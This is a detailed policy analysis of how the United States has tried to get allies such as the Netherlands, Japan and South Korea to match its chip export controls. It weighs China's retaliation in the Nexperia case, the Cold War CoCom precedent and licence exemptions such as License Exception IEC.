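That same month China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting the chips they assembled. It also told Nexperia's employees in China to ignore instructions from the company's Dutch headquarters, according to Tan. The chips are cheap, but carmakers can't easily replace them because few alternatives have passed the reliability tests. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might soon have to close.

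The Japan Times (2025) reported that Honda began cutting output at its American and Canadian plants on 27 October because of the shortage, and halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day. China's response to a Dutch decision had stopped a Japanese company's production in Mexico. An ally that considers only its own trade with China will therefore underestimate both the damage from retaliation and the pressure to back down that angry trading partners can put on it.

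### The truce of November 2025

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for one year from 10 November. Fortune (2025) reported that China would suspend its October mineral controls, end investigations of American chip companies, and issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium and other minerals to American users and their suppliers. These licences would not cover allied companies that had no American customers.

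China also agreed to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume shipments. Its commerce ministry announced exemptions on 1 November, and on 9 November it said it had taken steps to allow exports demonstrably for civilian use, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November, calling China's measures "a show of goodwill" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Tan places this reversal in January 2026, apparently by mistake. That was when European carmakers finally found a way around the shortage.

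The Dutch had been trying to get Nexperia exempted from the affiliates rule. They in effect got a one-year exemption, but only because Washington suspended the whole rule in a deal with Beijing that the Netherlands was not part of.

The truce survived its first year, though not by much. In November 2026 both governments extended the main suspensions by about two months.

| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Original end of suspension | New end of suspension |
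|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent affiliates rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Mineral and battery controls of October 2025 | China | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and related exports to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China also extended its suspension of some tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). Trump and Xi were friendly when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days later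 China announced the extension for gallium and germanium, again for only two months, which suggests that the meeting produced no lasting settlement.

If the affiliates rule returns in January, it will probably apply to Nexperia again, because the rule depends on who owns a company and the Dutch court took away Wingtech's voting rights but left it the shares.

### What China was punishing

It is debatable whether the export stop was retaliation for an export control. Karremans told members of parliament that no other country had pressured him, and his government said its concern was the chief executive's conduct. But CSIS's *New Momentum* says that American pressure over the affiliates rule led in part to the Dutch intervention. The minutes of the June meeting support CSIS's account, as does the Dutch government's admission that it was seeking an exemption from the rule.

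Both accounts can be true, because the American rule seems to have worsened the conflict inside the company, and that conflict gave the minister his own reason to intervene. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found signs that the chief executive had changed Nexperia's strategy under the threat of coming sanctions, and that the company had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The court added that the minister's order played no role in its decision.

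In September 2025 the Netherlands took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, rather than adopting a new export control. China might well have resented this even if Washington had never mentioned Nexperia. The case is therefore good evidence of how much damage China can do to an ally, and how quickly, but weaker evidence that another Dutch licence requirement for lithography machines would provoke the same response. The Netherlands had introduced such requirements in 2023 and 2024 without suffering anything comparable.

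Tan concludes that allies harmed by American decisions they weren't consulted on will eventually stop cooperating. Dutch officials had advance notice of the affiliates rule, but in Tan's view American officials presented it more as a ransom note than as an attempt to coordinate. If Tan is right, Washington exposed an ally to retaliation without getting a matching control in return.

### A company in two halves

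Nexperia remained divided after exports resumed. The Enterprise Chamber found that the split between its Chinese divisions and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, Nexperia says it no longer controls its Chinese businesses and has accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts.

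The Dutch side also had some leverage, because the Chinese plants depended on wafers from Europe and it stopped supplying them. That leverage may not have lasted. In August 2026 the head of Nexperia's Chinese business said it had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff, according to Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state-run China Daily. The executive was speaking at a product launch, and mass production doesn't mean that carmakers have approved the new chips. Still, the Chinese plants now have a strong reason to manage without Dutch wafers, just as European carmakers have a reason to manage without Chinese assembly.

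The dispute has also been expensive for Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech. Its revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, to 2.1 billion yuan, and it lost 623 million yuan after making a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. Most of the decline probably reflects Wingtech's loss of control over Nexperia rather than the export stop. Still, the case shows that Beijing can win concessions from an ally while a large Chinese company loses money in the same dispute.

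### The Chinese regulations of April 2026

China has since given itself broader legal powers for disputes of this kind. In April 2026 it issued the Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction by Foreign States. According to Just Security, they allow the authorities to forbid foreign companies operating in China from obeying foreign laws that China considers unjustifiably extraterritorial. The foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad, is an obvious target. The same month, China issued the Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, which took effect immediately. CSIS describes them as combining export controls, anti-sanctions provisions and other scattered powers in one framework.

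Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain a lithography machine in a Chinese factory. Washington uses the foreign direct product rule to require a licence for the spare parts, and then refuses to grant it. If ASML stops the work, China can treat its compliance with the American rule as illegal and punish it, but if ASML continues, it breaks American law and could lose access to American components that it needs for all its machines.

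A Dutch licence requirement would put ASML in a better position, because a state that controls exports from its own territory isn't applying its law in another country. Just Security argues that if allies matched the American controls, the foreign direct product rule would become unnecessary and China would lose its basis for using the regulations against their companies. That advantage covers only the first set of regulations. CSIS's account suggests that the supply-chain regulations aren't limited to extraterritorial controls, and China stopped Nexperia's exports before either set existed. When an ally replaces an American rule with its own, its company is no longer caught between American and Chinese law, but the government becomes more clearly responsible for the restriction and so a more obvious target for retaliation.

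The Nexperia dispute shows how contradictory duties work in practice, although it arose from a fight over ownership. Wingtech sued Nexperia in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May 2026, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over the company. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries, until August 2029. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in the Chinese case and not to enforce a further Chinese court order, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A bank or supplier that deals with both halves of Nexperia now has to consider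 the orders of two courts.

### How allies try to avoid retaliation

Fear of retaliation can change an ally's policy before China does anything. At an event in the summer of 2024, Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that some allies had not committed to tighter controls partly because they feared retaliation (Export Compliance Daily, *US Allies Hesitant to Control Chips Because of Chinese Retaliation*). They thought the United States could "absorb more retaliation" than they could, and Estevez said they were "probably right". Stephen Biegun, a Boeing executive and former State Department official, said at the same event that many of the affected companies had other products to sell in China and would be watching for retaliation against those.

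The easiest precaution for allies is to avoid naming China. In 2023 Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". The Dutch justified their controls with general aims, including avoiding unwanted long-term dependencies and preserving Dutch technological leadership. CSIS thinks both governments were probably trying to make retaliation less likely. Chinese officials still understood that the controls were aimed at China, and threatened both countries.

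Neutral wording may still have been useful, because it lets Beijing drop a matter without seeming to accept a public insult. A control that covers every destination is also harder to attack at the WTO as discriminatory, which was one of China's complaints about the American rules. But it means Japanese exporters need licences even for machines going to friendly countries. Tan considers it an illusion that Europeans can work with Washington on export controls without angering China. That is probably right, but the mild response to the first Dutch and Japanese controls suggests that allies can influence how much harm follows.

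Keeping the January 2023 understanding unpublished served the same purpose but had different drawbacks. If Washington promised the Dutch or Japanese any help against retaliation, they cannot publicly hold it to that promise. Their parliaments also cannot judge whether the bargain was a good one.

An ally can also let Washington act first, as happened with ASML's 1980i machine. There is no evidence that the Dutch government planned this, but until it took over the licensing, it could truthfully tell Beijing that the restriction was American. The April 2026 regulations make this tactic less attractive because they put companies that obey the American rule at risk.

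Other governments waited. In March 2024, when Washington wanted wider restrictions, Japan's trade ministry said it had no plans for new measures, South Korea was reluctant to join the existing group, and Germany had not taken a clear position, according to TRT World's *Will allies follow US lead for tighter chip restrictions on China?* (2024). Governments that had already joined kept their control lists narrow, which gave Beijing less to retaliate for.

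It is hard to tell whether allies delay controls and keep their lists short because they fear Chinese retaliation, since a government that cared only about its companies' sales would do the same. Japan and the Netherlands had large equipment sales to protect, and South Korea's chip exports to China were growing quickly. Germany is a more useful case because its companies mainly supply components for other countries' chipmaking machines, so it had less direct business in China to lose. The TRT World opinion piece attributes German hesitation to fear of retaliation by China, a major trading partner that also supplies critical raw materials. Secrecy and neutral wording are even better evidence that governments fear retaliation, because they don't protect exporters' sales and make sense only if a government is worried about how someone will react.

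### Whether the threat has deterred controls

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their most advanced machines in 2023 despite explicit Chinese warnings, and the Dutch tightened their controls the following year. These two countries matter most to the policy, and the threat of retaliation seems to have changed the form of their first controls more than their decision to adopt them.

The risk of retaliation has probably done more to prevent later steps. By 2024 Washington was asking for limits on servicing and for controls from more countries, and it made little progress on either. Estevez is the best source on why, but he is not neutral, since an American official had reason to blame Beijing rather than the terms he was offering. Counting the controls that allies adopted also understates the effect, because it misses those that ministers quietly decided not to propose.

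The Netherlands has more reason for caution now than it had in 2023. Just Security reports that the Dutch fear further alignment with American controls would complicate relations with China, which is increasingly confident in its tools of retaliation. The quick reversal on Nexperia supports that confidence. Karremans suspended the one-year order after only seven weeks, although the court's measures stayed in place and the Dutch controls on lithography machines were never part of the exchange.

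The United States suspended its affiliates rule 41 days after publishing it, in return for a delay to China's mineral controls. This is the clearest case of a government giving up an export control under Chinese pressure. It casts doubt on Estevez's assumption that the United States could absorb more retaliation than its allies. It also gives allies a new reason to hesitate, since a government that adopts a control at Washington's request could have to defend it after Washington has traded away its own.

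## Aid in exchange for an embargo: the Cold War precedent

The United States persuaded its allies to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that met in Paris. In its early years many members depended on American aid, and Congress passed a law threatening to end that aid if they shipped controlled goods. Some analysts now want a similar committee for chip technology, so it matters why allies cooperated the first time.

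### How the committee worked

CoCom grew out of talks between the United States, Britain and France, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Japan and every NATO ally except Iceland eventually belonged, and Australia became the 17th member in 1989. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom never became a treaty body because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

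The members negotiated lists of goods with military uses, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery, and each government applied the lists under its own laws. A related body, ChinCom, covered China. At the height of the Korean War, the restrictions on China were harsher than those on the Soviet Union, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*.

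Members had to agree unanimously on which products to control, as the economist Chad Bown (2023) notes, so one reluctant government could keep a product off the list. Selling a listed product to the bloc also required unanimous approval, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, so one strict government could block any sale. The United States vetoed sales more often than any other member.

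A member could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, exceptions rose into the thousands a year. The United States asked for many of them, which encouraged others to do the same. Some companies broke the rules. Japan's Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but did so after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The Soviet navy used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

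### What the aid paid for

The Marshall Plan gave 16 European countries $13.3 billion from 1948, all but $1.5 billion of it as grants. The American Interest (2018) puts its value at roughly $135 billion in 2018 dollars. Congress approved the plan before CoCom existed, so it wasn't a payment for joining, but it made joining much easier to afford.

Western Europe had long bought coal, grain and timber from Eastern Europe and paid for them with manufactured goods, some of which Washington now wanted to embargo. A country that lost this trade would have to buy its coal and grain elsewhere, mostly with dollars it didn't have. American aid supplied dollars. In a December 1952 letter, President Harry Truman told Congress that aid had helped Western Europe reduce its dependence on the East (Truman Library, 1952).

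The aid was also large compared with the trade at stake. Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) cites an American estimate that Western Europe would need $5 billion to $6 billion of imports from the East during its recovery, and would export about as much to the East. Marshall aid was worth more than twice those exports, and the embargo covered only some of them. Bown argues that Western Europe's financial dependence on this aid shaped what CoCom agreed to control in its early years. Seppain's *The Marshall Plan and US Embargo Policy, 1947–53* (1992) adds that Washington extended its controls abroad partly to stop American goods from reaching the Soviet bloc through Western Europe.

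### The threat to end aid

In May 1951 Congress passed the Kem Amendment, which denied economic aid to any country whose sales to the Soviet bloc included arms, anything that might be used to make arms, or anything the United States itself refused to sell there. Countries had to certify their compliance every month, according to a June statement from the Truman Library (1951), though the National Security Council could grant exceptions.

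That October, the more flexible Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act replaced it. The act is usually called the Battle Act, after Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on its history.

Under the act, Public Law 213 (1951), an administrator decided which goods belonged under embargo. Starting sixty days after the decision, any country that knowingly let those goods go to the Soviet bloc stood to lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The law allowed no exceptions for weapons and atomic energy materials, but when a country had allowed shipments of petroleum, strategic transport equipment or important inputs to arms production, the president could continue the aid if ending it "would clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States". The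 president first had to consider the country's contribution to common defence, the importance of the aid, the country's need for Soviet-bloc imports and the quality of its export controls, and then report the reasons to Congress.

The act also required the government to negotiate controls on less sensitive goods. A country that did not cooperate effectively on these controls could also lose its aid.

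Allies soon tested the law, and Truman continued their aid each time. The Netherlands let oil drilling equipment go to Poland, Italy let a grinding machine go to Romania, and a Danish shipyard delivered a 13,000-ton tanker to the Soviet Union, according to a July letter (Truman Library, 1952). Britain, France and Italy then allowed another $2.5 million of shipments, including metalworking machines and ball bearings.

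All these shipments fulfilled contracts or trade agreements that predated the embargo lists. The Europeans argued that breaking these agreements would damage the West's reputation, and the Soviet bloc had often already delivered the goods it was paying with. Washington asked the Europeans to freeze the remaining shipments during a joint review, and they cancelled about a quarter. This is the best evidence that the threat changed what allies did, although the review also gave American officials a chance to persuade them. The current dispute over servicing raises a similar problem, since ASML's Chinese customers bought their machines expecting the company to maintain them.

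In his December letter, Truman compared $2.5 million of shipments with more than $25 billion of American aid to Western Europe since the war. Britain and France together accounted for about four-fifths of defence spending by NATO's European members, and Truman thought the alliance's plans would collapse without them. Cutting off aid would also have made the allies more dependent on trade with the Soviet bloc, and so increased the flow of strategic goods that the penalty was meant to reduce.

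President Dwight Eisenhower made the same choice after Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and Britain shipped about $6 million of strategic goods, TIME reported. None of these allies lost its aid. The act stayed in force until another law superseded it in October 1979, according to the U.S. Code (2010).

Truman reported that no aid recipient was known to have shipped weapons or atomic materials, which would have triggered an automatic cutoff of aid. The threat may have deterred them, but NATO members also had good reasons of their own not to arm the Soviet Union. For other goods, the president could decide whether to cut off aid, and allies shipped them and kept their aid. They could reasonably conclude that Washington needed them too much to punish them over a few million dollars of machinery.

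### Aid, threats or fear

Scholars disagree about what sustained the embargo. Mastanduno (1988) found that in early 1950 some officials at the Commerce and Defense departments wanted to coerce reluctant allies if high-level talks failed. The State Department opposed this, and its position became American policy. Truman took the same position on the Danish tanker, writing in his letter to Congress that free nations could realise their strength only through actions "agreed upon freely by equal partners". Mastanduno gives more weight to the Korean War, which began in June 1950 and made Western Europeans more afraid of a Soviet attack and more willing to restrict trade.

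The historian Førland (2009), in *Cold Economic Warfare*, also dates the expansion of CoCom's lists to the Korean War, but emphasises pressure from Congress and the Commerce Department. The two accounts are compatible, because the war both frightened Europeans and gave American politicians a reason to demand more from them.

Fear of the Soviet Union did not always lead allies to support the embargo. Mastanduno notes that Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which were directly exposed to Soviet attack, were especially wary of the risks of economic warfare. In *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, Førland (1991) pointed out that governments which truly believed Moscow was bent on expansion should logically have ended all trade with it. Western European governments stopped well short of that, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences.

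Lisa Martin gives a more general answer in *Coercive Cooperation*, which covers 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and examines four in detail, including the technology controls against the Soviet Union. Martin found that countries often joined sanctions because a leading state used persuasion, threats and promises. These worked best when the leader's commitment was credible, which depended mainly on whether an international institution was involved and whether the leader accepted heavy costs itself. The United States met both conditions in CoCom's early years. In 1954, before the lists shrank, it controlled 113 more items than CoCom required. It now lets Nvidia sell some chips to China, which signals to allies that it is less willing to accept such costs.

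The order of events suggests that the Battle Act was the least important of the three influences. CoCom was operating before the act passed, and its lists shrank while the act was in force. The effects of aid and fear are harder to separate, because both were high around 1950 and had declined by 1954.

### Shorter lists as American leverage fell

After the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, Britain, under Winston Churchill, pressed for a much shorter embargo list. The United States resisted, but by August 1954 CoCom had cut its lists almost in half, according to Mastanduno.

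| CoCom list | Items before | Items after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| List I (embargoed) | 270 | 167 | 38% |
| List II (limited quantities) | 80 | 23 | 71% |
| List III (sales monitored) | 124 | 62 | 50% |
| Total | 474 | 252 | 47% |

In return, other members agreed to enforce the remaining controls better, in what Mastanduno calls a tacit exchange. The United States then shortened its own list to roughly match theirs. If it had kept all its old controls, it would have restricted more than 300 items that its allies could sell freely, and officials worried that they might have to control exports to Western Europe as well.

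Bown attributes Washington's declining influence to the recovery of Europe and Japan, which no longer needed American money. Britain's campaign suggests that allies had also wanted a narrower embargo than the one they had accepted. Even so, Lind and Mastanduno conclude that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its shorter list focused on goods of clear military importance. They draw on Mastanduno's *Economic Containment*, a history of the committee up to 1990.

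The United States tried a different threat in the early 1980s, when its European allies were helping to build a pipeline for Soviet gas. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to cover European companies. European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and fulfil their Soviet contracts. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. But the allies had never accepted that a gas pipeline was a military matter, so the case is weaker evidence of how they would react to threats over technology they already agree is dangerous.

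### Where the analogy breaks down

The United States and its close allies still make most of the technology they want to withhold, an important condition that is as favourable now as it was in the Cold War. A small group can therefore control the supply. It can also make side deals with outsiders, as Washington did then with neutral Sweden and Switzerland.

U.S. allies today trade much more with China than CoCom members did with the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union and its satellites accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Soviet leverage over supplies was also limited. In 1951 Italy, one of the more dependent countries, bought about an eighth of its imported coal from the bloc. China's dominance in rare earths gives it much more leverage.

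No current ally receives aid on anything like the scale of the Marshall Plan, so Washington has no comparable payment to offer or withdraw. Just Security cites the Battle Act as a precedent for the MATCH Act, but the newer bill would impose American controls on allied companies instead of ending aid to their governments. In that respect it is more like the pipeline sanctions.

Allies also disagree more about the danger than they did during the Cold War, when most CoCom members belonged to a military alliance directed against the Soviet Union. Japan and Australia now largely share Washington's view of China, but European governments are hedging, partly because American policy is volatile, according to The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026). South Korea and Taiwan have more to fear from China than the Netherlands does, but they may be more cautious as a result, like Denmark in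 1950.

The security benefit may be smaller too. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread foreign technology mattered more than the embargo. Chinese companies are much better at this, and scarcity gives them a reason to innovate. If so, an ally would be giving up more trade than in the 1950s for a shorter delay.

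### The case for a new committee

Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, and Emily Weinstein proposed "COCOM's Daughter" in 2022, after more than 30 countries had restricted exports to Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. They feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into their laws and routines. Many allies had so little authority to impose new export controls that they had to use their sanctions laws against Russia. In 2023 Wolf listed the objections he had heard, including that countries had no incentive to join and feared Chinese retaliation. He considered them valid but not insurmountable.

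Just Security proposes a narrower "CoCom 2.0", in which the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would begin by controlling chipmaking equipment. The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would require the State Department to coordinate controls with allies. Companies would face the same rules wherever they were based. If the controls also took effect on the same day in every member country, Chinese buyers could not stockpile as they did in 2022 and 2023.

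Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal committee. They argue that membership would force allies to choose publicly between the United States and China, and that a country such as South Korea might refuse to join, which would put Washington under pressure to punish it. They also expect a committee to attract demands for controls on human rights or economic grounds, which would make agreement harder. Wolf and Weinstein, however, wanted their regime to cover such issues.

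The smaller group proposed in Just Security would avoid some of these problems, especially if it stays as informal as the original. But the article also proposes extending the controls across the whole chip supply chain and limiting China's production of ordinary chips, which many allies do not regard as a military threat. This is close to the expansion Lind and Mastanduno warn about.

A new committee could still reassure the Netherlands and Japan that neither would take the other's lost orders, but it would not replace the sales that both gave up. American aid helped make up for lost sales in 1950, and a new committee would need some other way to do so.

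## Easier licensing for countries that match American controls

The United States can encourage allies to adopt matching controls, at no cost to its taxpayers, by exempting them from American licence requirements once they control the same goods themselves. Since 2024 it has done this for quantum computers, some chip technology and chipmaking machines. It also offered close partners easier access to AI chips and let Korean-owned factories in China import equipment freely, but it withdrew both concessions in 2025.

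### License Exception IEC

A license exception lets an exporter ship an item without the license it would otherwise need, as long as the shipment meets stated conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions*. The exception designed for allies, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), dates from 6 September 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) required a licence to send certain technologies anywhere in the world, but waived that requirement for countries that had put the same technologies on their own control lists. The items include quantum computers and the electronics they need that run at very low temperatures, printers that make metal parts, some etching machines, microscopes for inspecting chips, and the know-how for the transistors in the newest chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement did not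 yet control these items, though BIS promised to seek their addition.

A country qualifies item by item. If it controls quantum computers but not metal printers, it gets the exception only for quantum computers. Qualifying depends on whether the ally's control list uses equivalent technical parameters, not on how readily the ally approves sales to China. Companies can send the item to a qualifying country from the United States, or from another qualifying country, without an American licence, though they may still need a licence from the ally.

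The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list of eligible countries in a table on its website. Eight countries qualified for at least one item on the first day: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. By 2 December 2024, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Slovenia had joined them, according to the bureau's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list.

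South Korea lost little by its absence. BIS presumes it will approve licences to export these items to a group of countries made up mostly of Wassenaar members, including South Korea. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported concern that Korean companies would be at a disadvantage, but it also reported that the presumption would limit the damage. The South Korean trade ministry expected little effect for the same reason, according to Daum's *US' new export controls to have little impact on Korean businesses*.

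The Bureau of Industry and Security's own figures also suggest that the exception is worth little. In *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), the bureau estimated that adding Denmark and Finland and widening Japan's eligibility would reduce companies' submissions by 50. At about half an hour each, that saves about 25 hours of form-filling. Avoiding the wait for an answer probably helps companies more than avoiding the form, and some buyers may prefer a supplier that needs no permission. But the exception only eases trade among friendly countries, so it does nothing to replace a toolmaker's lost sales in China.

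Easier licensing may be more useful as a way to coordinate controls. A country can join by changing its own control list, and Russia has no veto. In *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* (2024), the law firm Dorsey saw a possible shift from the traditional multilateral regimes to plurilateral controls.

### The December 2024 chip equipment rule

An exemption is worth more if Washington would otherwise refuse the licence. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking machines, because Chinese companies were still buying machines that depended on American technology. The new rule for machines going to China exempts sellers in two groups of countries, unless the seller or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

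The first group has 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. They can stay in it without adopting a matching control. BIS explained that their governments belong to multilateral export control bodies and "have the authority to control" the most important machines.

The second group is any other country with equivalent controls. To qualify under the rule, a country must put the machine on its own control list and apply "the same license review policy" as the United States, so it would have to refuse the sales to China that Washington refuses.

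South Korea and Taiwan are not among the 33. Taiwan may be absent because it is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but South Korea is a member. CSIS also found that US allies can generally control chips and equipment that the multilateral lists leave out, and concluded that a lack of legal powers only partly explains why their controls fall short of American ones. BIS's stated reason therefore doesn't explain why it left South Korea out. The United States may have wanted a concession from South Korea that it had already obtained from Japan and the Netherlands, but the list also includes Iceland and Luxembourg, which were not part of the 2023 understanding.

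South Korea faces a stricter test than the countries that are already exempt. Japan, for example, is exempt but might fail that test, because it reportedly decided in 2023 not to apply a presumption of denial to its equipment controls.

A second new rule covers sales to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List, and is less strict for South Korea than for Taiwan. A Korean company shipping from South Korea needs an American licence for only one class of equipment, and only if South Korea lacks equivalent controls, while a Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan needs one for a much longer list of items.

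BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which matters most to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make so much of it. BIS exempted no country but created a narrow license exception for companies based in the United States or in a group of close partners that includes South Korea. These companies can send some less powerful memory directly to packaging plants in China, where it is joined to other chips, if the designer of the finished product bought the memory directly. A packaging plant owned by a company from outside the United States and these partners must return the finished chips to the memory supplier, which counts them. If more than 1% of the memory is unaccounted for, the supplier must resolve the discrepancy or report it to BIS within 60 days.

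### The same machine from Japan and from South Korea

Suppose a Chinese-owned factory orders an etching machine of a type covered by the rule for shipments to China. The manufacturer builds it entirely outside the United States, but one chip in its control unit comes from a factory that uses American tools. That chip is enough to bring the machine under American jurisdiction. How the rule then applies to the sale depends on the country the seller ships from.

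| | Shipped from Japan | Shipped from South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Does American jurisdiction reach the machine? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the seller need an American licence? | No, because Japan is on the list of 33 | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Who decides on the sale? | Japan, if its own list covers the machine | The United States, and also South Korea if its own list covers the machine |
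| Likely result if the factory makes advanced chips | Depends on Japanese policy | Refusal |
| Likely result if it makes only older chips | Depends on Japanese policy | Case-by-case decision |

A Japanese company would need an American licence if it shipped the machine from a subsidiary in South Korea, while a Korean company shipping it from Japan would not. The rule therefore gives equipment makers a reason to ship from exempt countries. The exemption doesn't cover American-made machines, which need a licence when shipped from either country.

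If Japan licenses exports more leniently than the United States, the exemption could let the Japanese seller win an order that its Korean competitor has to refuse. But the exempt ally would then be backfilling, which matching controls are supposed to prevent. BIS asked the 33 countries only to have the authority to control these machines, which made the exemption more attractive but weakened the control.

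### Easier access to AI chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office, dealt with what allies could buy. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), it created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and added a control on the weights (learned numerical values) of some advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* combined these controls with new license exceptions.

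The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. It exempted 18 allies, including Japan and South Korea, from its restrictions on chip sales, capped sales to about 120 other countries, and barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

This could have been a much stronger inducement than License Exception IEC, because a government that wants large AI data centres needs a steady supply of chips, and a country in the middle tier would have had good reason to seek promotion. But a country's tier did not depend on its controls on chipmaking equipment. South Korea was in the top tier six weeks after BIS left it off the list of 33, so it had the best access to chips without having to match American controls on that equipment.

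In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due to take effect on 15 May and promised to formally withdraw and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A country that had tightened its own controls in the hope of promotion would have gained nothing by doing so.

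### Korean-owned factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix had a different kind of permission for their factories in China. BIS had named the factories as validated end-users, which let them import specified American goods without a licence for each shipment. This permission went to particular companies and did not depend on South Korea's own controls, but it mattered more to South Korea than License Exception IEC because the factories rely on new equipment.

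In late August 2025 BIS announced that it was ending this status. It also did not intend to license expansions or technology upgrades at the affected factories. One of them was a Dalian factory that SK Hynix had finished buying from Intel earlier that year, Export Compliance Daily reported, and losing the status affected what the factory was worth.

Both companies now depend on one-year approvals, and each renewal gives Washington an opportunity to ask Seoul for something in return, including export controls.

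### Whether any country changed its law to qualify

The evidence that exemptions lead countries to adopt new controls is mixed. Japan published new controls in July 2024, two months before the American rule, and they took effect in September. Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items* lists quantum computers, chips designed for very low temperatures, electron microscopes and related software, and know-how for the newest transistors. On 17 September BIS made Japan eligible for License Exception IEC on those same items. The exemption looks like a reward for a decision Japan had already made, though BIS may have promised it privately before Japan acted, since BIS described the controls as the result of extensive discussions with partners.

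Japan added more items to its export controls in May 2025, when it already knew about the exception and still did not qualify for it on metal printers and several quantum technologies. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025), a summary by the Japanese trade ministry, says the purpose was to prevent military use of important new technologies, in coordination with other countries. Japan may also have wanted to qualify for the exception, but the timing alone can't show that.

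South Korea is a more promising case. In December 2024, three months after BIS left it out of License Exception IEC, its trade ministry proposed controls on 21 advanced technologies and items, including quantum computers and 3D printing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*. The controls took effect on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Update of dual-use goods list subject to export controls*. The ministry announced its plan only days after the American chip equipment rule, too soon to have been responding to it. It could have been responding to the September exclusion, but it had said at the time that the exclusion would do little harm. South Korea also updates its list for other reasons. In July 2026 it proposed changes to reflect coordination among international control regimes, according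 to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026).

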